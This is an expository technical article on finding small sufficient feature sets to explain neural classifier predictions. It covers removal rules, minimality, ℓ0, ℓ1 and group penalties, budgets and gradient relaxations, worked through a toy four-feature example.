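# Sparse and Grouped Explanations of Neural Classifiers: Selecting a Few Features While Keeping the Prediction

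## What does it mean to explain a prediction by a few features?

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table to one of several classes. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the classifier predicts the positive class when that score is above zero. A large network computes its scores from millions of parameters, so a person who inspects them learns little about why a particular input received its label.

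Many explanation methods assign an importance value to every feature, where a feature is one selectable unit of the input, such as a pixel, an image region, a word or a table column. Others return a short list of features that are said to be enough on their own to reproduce the prediction. Such a list is a sufficient set, but it also has other names. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call it a "sufficient input subset" in *What made you do this?*, researchers with a background in logic prefer "abductive explanation" or "sufficient reason", and in work on text the selected words are usually called a "rationale".

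Explaining a prediction by a few features means finding the smallest set S of features such that the classifier still gives its original output when only S is kept. One can also write S as a mask, a vector with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to remove, and then look for the mask with the fewest ones. The set has to be small for the explanation to be informative. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the complete input is always sufficient to preserve the output but explains nothing.

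A toy classifier with four features is enough to show most of the complications. Let its score be

3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 2.5

and let it predict the positive class when the score is above 0. For an input in which all four features equal 1, the score is 4. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this to a probability of 0.98 for the positive class. Which features explain that prediction?

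### Removing a feature

Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so keeping only S requires some way to fill in the others. In the formula above, for example, x₂ cannot simply be left out. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that all of them depend on some convention for simulating a missing feature. That convention is the removal rule. Some methods set removed features to zero or paint removed pixels grey. Others blur part of the image, draw replacement values at random from the data, or use a generative model to fill the gap.

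These choices can cause problems. Covert and colleagues note that blurring leaves large smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, so it removes only part of the information. A zero can itself carry information. Carter and colleagues masked features with their average values because masking with zeros shifted their networks' predictions more. Any rule may also produce an input that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with most of its pixels blacked out.

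*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the rules into three groups, each with its own definition of a sufficient set. Below, x is the input, S is the set of features that keep their values from x, and z supplies the values of the other features.

Under a fixed baseline, z is one chosen input, such as all zeros. S is sufficient if the classifier predicts the same class for the mixture of x and z as for x. Checking this takes one run of the classifier, but the result holds only for that baseline. A fixed baseline makes most sense when it has a meaning of its own. For instance, some language models learn to treat a special mask token as a missing word.

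Under random replacement, z comes from a probability distribution. S is sufficient if

Pr[class of z = class of x, given that z agrees with x on S] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure rate that the user will tolerate. (Some papers write δ for the threshold itself.) Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, gave an early version of this definition for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, where each removed feature becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance. They also observed the trade-off that comes with it: a stricter threshold will generally need a larger set.

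Under worst-case replacement, S is sufficient only if the class stays the same for every z within a stated range, which may be the whole input space or only the inputs within distance ε of x. A single counterexample disqualifies the set. This definition suits safety-critical systems, where one bad combination of values could matter. Critics find it rigid, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports the common complaint that it can produce very large, uninformative sets. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, notes that no number of queries to a model can confirm the condition over a continuous input space, because there are infinitely many completions to try. It uses a probability threshold instead. The full guarantee requires access to the network's internals and a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output.

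In the four-feature example, the baseline is zero, and random replacement sets each removed feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The results for several choices of S follow.

| Features kept | Score, others at 0 | Probability of positive class | Random completions that stay positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 of 1 |
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 8 of 8 |
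| 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 6 of 8 |
| none | −2.5 | 0.08 | 10 of 16 |

Keeping {1} preserves the class, and so does keeping {2, 3}. Keeping {2} does not preserve the class at the zero baseline, but it does in 6 of the 8 random completions, so {2} is sufficient under random completion if we accept a failure rate of 25%. For the same classifier and input, whether {2} is sufficient therefore depends on how the other features are removed.

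A different baseline changes the answer again. If each feature averages 0.5 and removed features take that value, the score with no features kept is 0.75. The classifier already predicts the positive class for the average input, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. Carter and colleagues designed their method to return no explanation in this case, reasoning that the prediction is a sort of default and that it is hard to say which aspect of the input is responsible for it.

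The range matters just as much for worst-case replacement. If each removed feature may move by up to 0.5 from its original value of 1, the score cannot fall below 0.75, and the empty set is again sufficient. If features may move by up to 1, the worst case sets all the removed features to zero, and {1} and {2, 3} are both sufficient. If they may move by up to 2, down to −1, neither of those sets is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set is {1, 2}. An explanation reported without its range is therefore hard to interpret, because a very short one may mean that the classifier relies on few features, or only that the researcher let the other features vary very little.

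Random replacement also requires choosing whether the draws should respect correlations between features. Suppose that in real data feature 1 equals 1 whenever feature 2 does. Draws that respect this correlation always set feature 1 to 1 when feature 2 is fixed at 1, so {2} becomes sufficient with certainty, even though feature 2 alone does not determine the class. Covert and colleagues argue for such draws because they say no other approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but they concede that the draws are hard to compute. The drawback is that the explanation then describes both the data and the classifier.

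### Subset-minimal and smallest

In the example at the zero baseline, {1} and {2, 3} are both subset-minimal, meaning that neither stays sufficient if any of its features are dropped. Feature 2 alone leaves a score of −0.5, feature 3 alone leaves −1.5, and the empty set leaves −2.5. Only {1} is a smallest sufficient set, which the literature calls "cardinally minimal". Every smallest sufficient set is subset-minimal, but not every subset-minimal set is smallest. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a three-feature classifier and worst-case replacement, where {2, 3} is subset-minimal even though {1} is also sufficient.

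The distinction matters because common algorithms guarantee only the weaker property. They start from the full input and go through the features one at a time, dropping each one whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged. Refaeli and colleagues warn that the result can depend strongly on the order. In the example, an algorithm that tries feature 1 first can drop it, because the other three still give a score of 1. It then has to keep features 2 and 3, drops feature 4, and stops at {2, 3}. An algorithm that works from feature 4 down to feature 2 arrives at {1}. The gap can be much larger than one feature. If a classifier predicts the positive class when feature 1 is present or when features 2 to 100 are all present, then an input with all 100 features has one subset-minimal set of size 1 and another of size 99. Finding the smallest set for a real network is computationally very hard.

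Testing one feature at a time can also miss a smaller sufficient set if adding features can make a sufficient set insufficient. Under worst-case replacement, adding features never does this, because fixing more of the input leaves fewer possible completions. With a fixed baseline, it can. If the example had a fifth feature, also equal to 1, with weight −1, the full score would be 3. Keeping {1} would still give 0.5 and the positive class, but keeping {1, 5} would give −0.5 and the negative class. Random replacement can have the same problem. In such cases, dropping either of two features alone may make a set insufficient even though dropping both would not, so single-feature tests would keep both. *MiSS* assumes that larger sets stay sufficient, and its proof that single deletions are enough depends on this assumption.

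If several sufficient sets exist, it may be better to report more than one. Carter and colleagues find one set, mask it out, and search the remaining features for another, repeating this until the features left no longer support the prediction. For the toy input, this yields {1} and then {2, 3}. In one of their experiments, a network gave a beer review a positive score for aroma, and the procedure found three separate groups of words in the review that were each sufficient for a positive score.

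### Keeping the class or keeping the score

So far "the original output" has meant the predicted class. {1} preserves that class but lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.62, so it does not explain why the classifier was so confident.

A stricter version of the task therefore constrains the score. Carter and colleagues require it to stay above a threshold that the user picks. With a threshold of 0.9 on the probability, the smallest sufficient set in the example grows to {1, 2}. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) instead requires the average output, over random replacements, to stay within a tolerance ε of the original. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) start from the strictest condition, that the mask must leave the probabilities of all classes unchanged. In the example, this would require keeping all four features, since each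 adds something to the score. In practice, researchers relax the condition, usually through a penalty or a budget on the size of the mask.

Whether the selected features should preserve the predicted class or the score depends on the question. A loan applicant who wants to know what secured the approval probably needs only the class to be preserved. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis with a score of 98% needs the score to be preserved.

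### Sufficient and necessary features

A sufficient set can contain features that are not necessary for the prediction. In the toy input, {1} is sufficient, but removing feature 1 still leaves a positive score of 1 because of features 2, 3 and 4. No single feature is necessary here, and changing the class requires removing {1, 2} or {1, 3}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that these two kinds of explanation determine each other under worst-case replacement. Every subset-minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal class-changing set, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. The same is true with the two kinds swapped. In the example, if each feature may be 0 or 1, {1} and {2, 3} each share a feature with both {1, 2} and {1, 3}. An algorithm that lists all explanations of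 one kind can therefore also produce the other.

Definitions of necessity vary more than definitions of sufficiency. Ignatiev and colleagues call a set of features necessary if changing them can alter the class. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set necessary only if removing it returns the output to roughly what the classifier would give with no information at all. Removing {1, 2} flips the class but leaves a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the empty input, so some evidence for the positive class remains. Because a small sufficient set can omit important features, the paper proposes searching for a set that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, with a weight that lets the user favor one over the other.

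A third approach comes from logic, where "x is necessary for y" is the converse of "x is sufficient for y". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes how this leads to measuring sufficiency by P(y given x) and necessity by P(x given y). The toy classifier labels 10 of the 16 possible yes-or-no inputs positive. These include all 8 inputs with x₁ = 1, so x₁ = 1 has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.8. For x₂ = 1, sufficiency is 0.75 and necessity is 0.6. These probabilities describe how the classifier behaves over many inputs, not what happened with a particular one.

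### One input or the whole model

Statisticians were selecting features long before neural networks became common. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, fits a linear model while pushing many of its weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding features from the model. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, call this static selection because it happens once, during training. Explaining a single prediction requires dynamic selection, in which the choice of features depends on the input, because a word that is irrelevant in one film review may decide the label of another.

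The toy classifier shows how much the answers can differ. On yes-or-no inputs its rule simplifies to "feature 1, or both feature 2 and feature 3", and feature 4 never affects the class. The smallest set that is sufficient for every input is therefore {1, 2, 3}. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), {1} is enough, and for (0, 1, 1, 0) the smallest set is {2, 3}. The all-zero input is negative, and ruling out the positive class takes {1, 2} or {1, 3}. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that in larger models a set that must work for every input often includes nearly all the features. Such a set can still be useful for deciding what data to collect, but it is too broad to explain a single decision.

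Selecting features separately for each input makes explanations shorter but less general. Learning that {1} was enough for one applicant does not show that it will be enough for the next, and an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever relies on a protected attribute needs an answer that covers the whole model.

### Compactness, faithfulness and human interpretability

The search for small sufficient sets has three different aims. Compactness is how few features, or how small a share of the input, the explanation uses. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier actually used to reach its output. Human interpretability is how well the explanation helps a reader understand the prediction. Much of the literature treats compactness as a route to interpretability, and Bassan, Huang and Katz describe it as a well-established principle that smaller explanations are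 easier to interpret. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but none of the three aims guarantees another.

An explanation can use few pixels and preserve the prediction without showing a person which part of the image mattered. Vandenhirtz and Vogt demonstrate this by hiding 80% of an image's pixels behind an evenly spaced mask, which hardly changes predictive performance. Their own method selects whole regions, so that a viewer might recognise what remains.

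A compact explanation is not necessarily faithful either. In the toy example, the set {2, 3} is sufficient and cannot be shortened, yet it leaves out the feature with the largest weight in the score. The full formula, with all its weights, is completely faithful to the toy classifier. A similar list for a photograph with 50,000 pixels would be just as faithful but too long to be useful.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful from whether people find it convincing. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce a well-written justification for each prediction, but nothing ties that justification to the computation behind the prediction. Another example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is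 wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, such as one that a judge reads alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

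Treviso and Martins start from nearly the opposite position, treating an explanation as a short message from an explainer to a layperson. They measure success by how often the layperson can recover the classifier's prediction from the message alone. This makes it possible to measure how well an explanation works for people, but when the explainer and the layperson are both models trained together, they could learn a code in which an irrelevant word stands for "positive". To prevent this, Treviso and Martins forbid the explainer to send very common words such as "the", and they hide the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time during training.

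## How do penalties and budgets make an explanation small?

Of the three aims, compactness is the easiest to write as a formula. Let m be a mask, and let L(m) be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output on the masked input moves away from its output on the full input. The most direct way to ask for a small explanation is to minimise

L(m) + λ‖m‖₀

where ‖m‖₀, called the ℓ0 norm, is the number of non-zero entries in the mask, and λ sets the price of each selected feature. The second term is a sparsity penalty. The alternative is a budget, which minimises L(m) on the condition that ‖m‖₀ is at most k.

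Both versions are hard to solve. Researchers would like to find masks by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, which repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that lowers the objective. But gradient descent can't use the count, because small changes to a mask entry rarely affect it. Lowering an entry from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged, and it drops only when the entry reaches exactly zero. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem by noting that the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The other option is to try every mask, but n features have 2ⁿ masks. That is 16 masks for four features, but for the pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of masks has more than 15,000 digits.

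Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced the same two obstacles in pruning, which means removing weights from a network to make it smaller. Much of the mathematics of sparse explanations comes from that work. Choosing a mask over weights is the same optimisation problem as choosing a mask over pixels, although a pruned network needs only one mask and a set of explanations needs one for every input.

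### The ℓ1 penalty and soft thresholding

The lasso replaces the count of nonzero entries with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This sum falls whenever any entry moves towards zero, so gradient descent can reduce it.

To see what the penalty does, suppose that each feature j has some evidence aⱼ, meaning the value its mask entry would take if there were no penalty, and that moving away from this value costs half the squared distance. For each feature we then minimise

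½(mⱼ − aⱼ)² + λ|mⱼ|

For positive mⱼ the derivative is mⱼ − aⱼ + λ, which equals zero at mⱼ = aⱼ − λ. If the evidence is smaller than λ, that point lies below zero and the best choice is zero itself. For positive evidence the solution is therefore

mⱼ = max(aⱼ − λ, 0)

This is soft thresholding. With evidence (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and λ = 0.3, it gives (0.6, 0.2, 0).

Suppose the penalty is instead a flat 0.1 for each non-zero entry. Dropping feature j adds ½aⱼ² to the objective, and keeping it adds 0.1 whatever its value, so a feature that stays keeps its value aⱼ. Dropping the three features would add 0.405, 0.125 and 0.02 respectively. Only the last of these is below 0.1, so the solution is (0.9, 0.5, 0).

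The two penalties select the same features, but ℓ1 also subtracts 0.3 from the value of each one it keeps. Louizos and colleagues likewise note that the lasso produces zeros by shrinking values, while the count penalty doesn't shrink them. The difference matters to anyone who reads mask values as importance scores. The ratio of evidence for the first two features is 9 to 5, but after soft thresholding the ratio of their mask values is 3 to 1.

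A squared penalty, known as ℓ2, shrinks every value but sets none to zero. Adding ¼mⱼ² to the squared distance divides every value by 1.5 and gives (0.6, 0.33, 0.13). ℓ1 remains in use because it produces exact zeros. For example, *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) applies ℓ1 to masks over the columns of a patient's record, so that irrelevant columns switch off completely.

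### Dimming

Shrinkage becomes a more serious problem when the mask multiplies a classifier's input. In the toy classifier, the four weights add up to 6.5. When every feature equals 1, a soft mask with every entry set to 0.4 gives a score of 0.4 × 6.5 − 2.5 = 0.1, so the class is still positive. This mask has an ℓ1 norm of 1.6. The binary mask that keeps only features 2 and 3 is a genuine explanation and has a norm of 2. A mask that removes no features can therefore have a smaller ℓ1 norm than one that removes half of them. Images are especially prone to this problem because a darker photograph usually shows the same object.

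Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train an image classifier together with a second network that produces a mask for each image, and they fill the masked regions with noise that matches the image's mean and spread. They reject a plain ℓ1 penalty because, they argue, uniform dimming can often satisfy it without showing the viewer which regions were sufficient. They want mask values close to 0 or 1, with soft edges between regions.

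Their replacement works on the distribution of mask values. For each image, they use the mean and variance of the mask's values to fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1). The penalty measures how far the fitted distribution is from a target beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The target has a mean of about 0.29 and is concentrated near 0 and 1. A uniformly dimmed mask could match that mean, but it would still receive a large penalty because its values have no spread.

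The argument is sound, but Formby and colleagues did not test it directly. They removed loss terms one at a time and never substituted ℓ1 for the new penalty, so we can't tell how much worse ℓ1 would have been. Their results do confirm that some sparsity term is necessary. When they removed it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on masked images rose from 67.2% to 74.9%, and the masks were almost uniformly white.

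Another remedy is to add a penalty that is lowest when mask entries are 0 or 1. *SPAR* (2026), a method for pruning models that control robots, uses the entropy of each entry m, −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). This penalty is 0.67 for an entry of 0.4 and zero for an entry of 0 or 1. *SPAR* also penalises the distance between the sum of the mask and a target count. Neither term would be enough alone, because entries between 0 and 1 can add up to the right total, and the entropy is zero whether the mask keeps everything or removes everything. With both terms, the two mask sums came within 0.05% of their targets of 224 and 1,664 channels by step 3,000 of training.

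The ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) also measures sparsity, but it ignores brightness because it stays the same when every entry shrinks by the same factor. Its square acts as an effective number of active entries, which is 4 for the dimmed mask (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) use the ratio on the internal features of image models, where plain ℓ1 penalties had shrunk useful features and left some units permanently inactive. The formula could also be applied to input masks, but they did not try this.

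The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, adds a squared penalty to the ℓ1 penalty to handle correlated features. If two columns of a table are identical, the ℓ1 penalty is the same for weights of (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), since both sum to 0.6. The squares sum to 0.36 and 0.18, so the elastic net penalty is lower when both copies are kept. This makes the selection longer but less arbitrary. The squared penalty does not help against dimming, and it should make dimming worse on a soft mask, because for a given total it is smallest when the values are spread evenly.

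Louizos and colleagues show a better place to apply the squared penalty. They split each weight into a size and a gate that decides whether the weight is present. They apply the count penalty to the gate and the squared penalty to the size, and define the squared penalty so that it doesn't shrink the gate further. A classifier that selects its own features can use the same division, with an ℓ2 penalty on its weights and a count penalty on its mask.

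The most complete remedy is to allow only 0 and 1 in the mask. The ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms are then equal and dimming is impossible, but the mask can no longer change gradually, so gradient descent cannot optimize it.

### Penalty weight, budget or threshold

A penalty weight sets how much a feature must lower the loss to stay in the explanation. With a count penalty of 0.1, a feature stays if it lowers the loss by more than 0.1, so the number of features kept depends on the input. A budget fixes the number of features and lets the loss vary. A third method computes a soft mask, then keeps only the features above a threshold that depends on the input, such as half the mask's largest value. The table applies each rule to three inputs with different evidence.

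| Evidence for three features | Kept with a count penalty of 0.1 | Kept with a budget of 2 | Kept at half the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The second row shows why λ is hard to compare across inputs. The evidence is weak but evenly spread, and the penalty leaves no features in the explanation, although the prediction presumably had some basis. The loss may have a smaller scale for that input, for instance because the classifier was less confident. The same λ can therefore give three features for one prediction and none for another, even if the first prediction is no more complicated than the second.

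Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a general argument against using fixed penalties for requirements that must be met. They argue that a penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself because it only weighs one quantity against another, possibly in different units, and that a value that works for one task may fail on another. In their example, a network had to end up with half its weights, and finding a suitable λ took seven complete training runs, two to bracket the value and five to narrow it down.

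Sparsity can also change very unevenly with λ. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) used a count penalty to prune ResNet18, an image classifier. Over several orders of magnitude of λ, more than 80% of the network's gates stayed open, and then the share dropped abruptly below 40%. Tuning could be harder for explanations, because the search for the right λ might have to start again with each image.

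Some explanation sizes cannot be obtained with any λ. Suppose the loss is 1.0 with no features, 0.9 with the best single feature and 0.2 with the best pair, as can happen when two features are informative only together. The penalised totals are 1.0, 0.9 + λ and 0.2 + 2λ. The pair has the lowest total when λ is below 0.4 and the empty set has the lowest when λ is above 0.4, so no λ selects the single feature. A budget of one feature does select it, though an explanation with such a high loss may not be useful. *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (2016) shows similar behaviour for problems with a squared-error loss. The solutions of the penalised problem change in steps as the penalty weight varies, and with noisy data they probably never coincide with those of the constrained problem.

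Budgets need their own machinery. The usual approach is to keep the penalty but let λ adjust itself during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(size − budget))

where η is a step size. While the mask is over budget the price rises, and once it is under budget the price falls. Gallego-Posada and colleagues found that λ could build up during the early violations and then push the network well below its target, so they reset it to zero as soon as the target was met. With this change they reached the densities they asked for across a wide range of targets. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, use a self-adjusting λ to select words from beer reviews, and their model picked out 13% of the words for a beer's look and 7% for its smell, as specified. The target governs the expected rate during training, so it does not cap the selection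 from any particular review.

A method can also impose a budget exactly. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, by alternating between two versions of the mask. One follows the gradient of the loss, and the other is a copy that keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A term in the objective pulls the two together over 50 rounds. Sunger and colleagues compared this limit on the number of nonzero values with an ℓ1 limit set to allow the same amount of mask, and the limit on the number did as well or better in every analysis.

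The effect of a budget also depends on which pixels it is a share of. Sunger and colleagues set k to half of the non-black pixels in each image, because their images of retinal vessels are mostly black background. In Formby and colleagues' ultrasound scans, the black background alone largely satisfied the sparsity penalty, and the masks often kept the whole central part of the scan. Other image methods set a target area and compare the sorted mask values with it.

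De Cao and colleagues limit the change in the output rather than the number of words. Their method, DiffMask, trains a small network to predict which words a text classifier can do without. It minimises the number of words kept, on the condition that the output changes by no more than a fixed margin for any input. This is close to the definition of a smallest sufficient set, and it makes explanations comparable, since a longer one means that more words were needed to keep the prediction. In practice, a single self-adjusting multiplier for the whole dataset enforces the margin on average, not for each text.

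Thresholds are convenient, but they are applied too late to influence the mask. *GraSS* (2025), a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, uses an ℓ1 penalty to choose which coordinates of a gradient to keep. The penalty cannot guarantee exactly k coordinates, so the method can adjust the threshold until k pass. The paper warns that the result may be poor if the mask values are far from 0 and 1. In the dimmed toy mask, all four entries equal 0.4. A fixed threshold of 0.5 removes all four features and flips the class, while keeping exactly two requires breaking a four-way tie. It is safer to lower the threshold until the classifier returns its original class, because this at least checks the prediction on the features the reader will see.

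Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties where the quantity is a soft preference, and compactness often is one. Sweeping λ is reasonable for a researcher who wants to see how the loss changes as explanations get shorter, but a clinician who only has time to look at five features needs a budget. Jacquier and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping a hard limit of k active features per image and adding a penalty before the selection, either the ratio described above or an ℓ1 term on the features that were not selected. Both penalties made the images that activated a given feature more alike in nearly all their tests, without making the features worse at reconstructing the original data.

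### Passing gradients through a discrete choice

Most methods that produce true zeros select features at random, giving each feature a probability πⱼ of being kept. The expected number of selected features is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) still uses this sum as its sparsity penalty. The loss is harder to optimize, because the classifier is given a sampled mask of zeros and ones, and a small change in πⱼ usually leaves that mask unchanged.

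**Score-function estimators** (also called REINFORCE) avoid differentiating the sample. They draw a mask, measure the loss, and multiply it by the gradient of the mask's log-probability. Suppose a single feature is kept with probability π = 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 when it is kept and 1.0 when it is removed. Raising π changes the expected loss at a rate of 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so π should go up. The estimator returns 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if the draw keeps the feature and −1.0/0.5 = −2 if the draw removes it. The average is the correct −0.8, but half of the draws give the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 from the loss gives −0.8 in both cases.

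A perfect baseline exists here because there is only one feature. With many features, a single loss value is the feedback for all of them. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The estimator's advantage is that it needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

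**Concrete sampling** separates the randomness from the parameters. Jang and colleagues developed it at the same time as Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and it is also known as Gumbel-softmax. It starts from a known way to draw one of n options with probabilities proportional to α₁, …, αₙ: add independent noise Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to each log αᵢ, with uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1, and take the option with the largest total. Taking the largest has no useful derivative, so the method replaces it with a softmax:

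Xᵢ = exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log αⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a clean choice. For a single keep-or-remove decision, this reduces to

s = sigmoid((log α + log u − log(1 − u))/τ)

where log α is now the log-odds of keeping the feature and the sigmoid is the logistic formula used earlier to turn scores into probabilities. With even odds and a draw of u = 0.7, s is 0.70 at a temperature of 1, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.9998 at 0.1. For any fixed draw, s varies smoothly with α, and gradients can pass through it.

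The gradients are biased because they are computed for the softened problem, not the discrete one. Low temperatures reduce the bias but make the gradients noisy, so Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. In one of their tests, networks with 200 binary units predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The relaxation reached a loss of 58.5, compared with 72.0 for the score-function estimator. Maddison and colleagues compared their own relaxation with a stronger score-function method and found that each sometimes performed better. A common variant, the straight-through estimator, sends a hard 0 or 1 to the classifier but uses the gradient of the soft value in the backward pass.

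**Stretched distributions** deal with a remaining flaw, which is that s never equals exactly zero. A feature at 0.01 looks removed, but a network can multiply it back up, and De Cao and colleagues treat any non-zero value as a leak of information. Louizos and colleagues stretch s from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and then clip it:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Any s below 0.083 becomes exactly 0, and any s above 0.917 becomes exactly 1. At even odds and a temperature of 0.5, each happens on about 23% of draws. The remaining draws fall between 0 and 1 and provide the gradient. The probability that z is non-zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of non-zero values is still easy to penalise. The distribution of z is called the hard concrete distribution. Bastings and colleagues apply the same stretching and clipping to a different starting distribution.

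To measure how close this comes to the true optimum, De Cao and colleagues found the best masks for a small sentiment classifier by exhaustive search and compared them with the masks from two gradient methods. The hard concrete masks matched the search results better than the REINFORCE masks did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.8 against 73.6. But the hard concrete masks were optimal for only 33% of sentences, and the REINFORCE masks for 9%, so even on short texts a relaxed search usually finds a good mask but not the smallest one.

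*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) replaces a proportion of each feature with a value drawn at random from the data, instead of sampling which features to keep. An entry of 0.7 means 70% original and 30% replacement. The method uses an ℓ1 penalty, but there is less to gain from dimming a feature here, because a half-kept feature is mixed with noise as well as fainter. A feature counts as selected if its final entry exceeds 0.5. On synthetic data the method ran in 5 seconds, while INVASE, an earlier method that uses a score-function estimator, took 79 minutes. However, INVASE also had about 30 times as many parameters.

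### Raising the penalty during training

If a network learns to select features and to predict from them at the same time, a strong penalty at the start can remove features before the network has found out that they are useful. A removed feature then has little chance to prove itself. Ellinson and colleagues therefore raise λ over the T rounds of training:

λₜ = (t/T)^q × λ_max

Halfway through, λ has reached 71% of its maximum with q = 0.5, 50% with q = 1 and 25% with q = 2. They tested these schedules on six synthetic datasets for which they knew the relevant features. The average F1 score for finding those features was 44 with q = 0.5, 83 with q = 1 and 97 with q = 2. Almost all of the loss at low q came from missed features. With q = 0.5, the method found only 38% of the relevant ones. Raising q from 2 to 5 lowered the score only slightly, to 95, but increased the share of false selections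 from 2.5% to 6.7%.

All the schedules end at the same λ, so the final objective is identical and the differences come from how λ changes during the run. But a higher q also lowers the average penalty over the whole run, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from the timing. Cooling the temperature, as Jang and colleagues do, is a separate adjustment that makes each choice more decisive, whereas raising λ reduces the number of selected features.

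## Why penalise groups of features, and how are the groups chosen?

The penalties described so far apply to each feature separately, wherever it lies in the input. This is a serious weakness for images, as Vandenhirtz and Vogt showed with their evenly spaced mask. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier given only a fifth of the pixels reached 94.56% accuracy, compared with 95.79% for one given the whole image. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that the pixels kept by the mask still show the picture at a lower resolution.

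A learned mask can be just as uninformative. InfoMask, an earlier method that chooses pixels one by one, reached 94.69% accuracy in Vandenhirtz and Vogt's tests on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. Only 38.55% of its selected pixels lay on the labelled object, almost the same as the 38.52% expected from a random mask. Sparsity over individual pixels is therefore too easy to satisfy, and one remedy is to keep or remove all the pixels of a region, or all the words of a phrase, together.

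### Group, sparse group and fused penalties

The group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006, divides the features into groups and adds the penalty

λ Σ_g ‖m_g‖₂

where m_g is the part of the mask that belongs to group g. The ℓ2 norm is not squared here, and this is what allows whole groups to reach exactly zero. Suppose, as with soft thresholding, that moving the mask away from the evidence a_g costs half the squared distance. The solution is then

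m_g = max(1 − λ/‖a_g‖₂, 0) × a_g

A group stays if the norm of its evidence exceeds λ, and all its values shrink by the same factor.

Suppose one pair of features has evidence (0.6, 0.6) and another has evidence (0.7, 0). An ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.65 removes both values of 0.6 and keeps only the 0.7. No choice of λ would make ℓ1 keep the first pair and drop the 0.7. The group penalty compares the norms of the two pairs, which are about 0.85 and 0.7. With λ = 0.75, it keeps the first pair, shrunk to about (0.07, 0.07), and drops the second.

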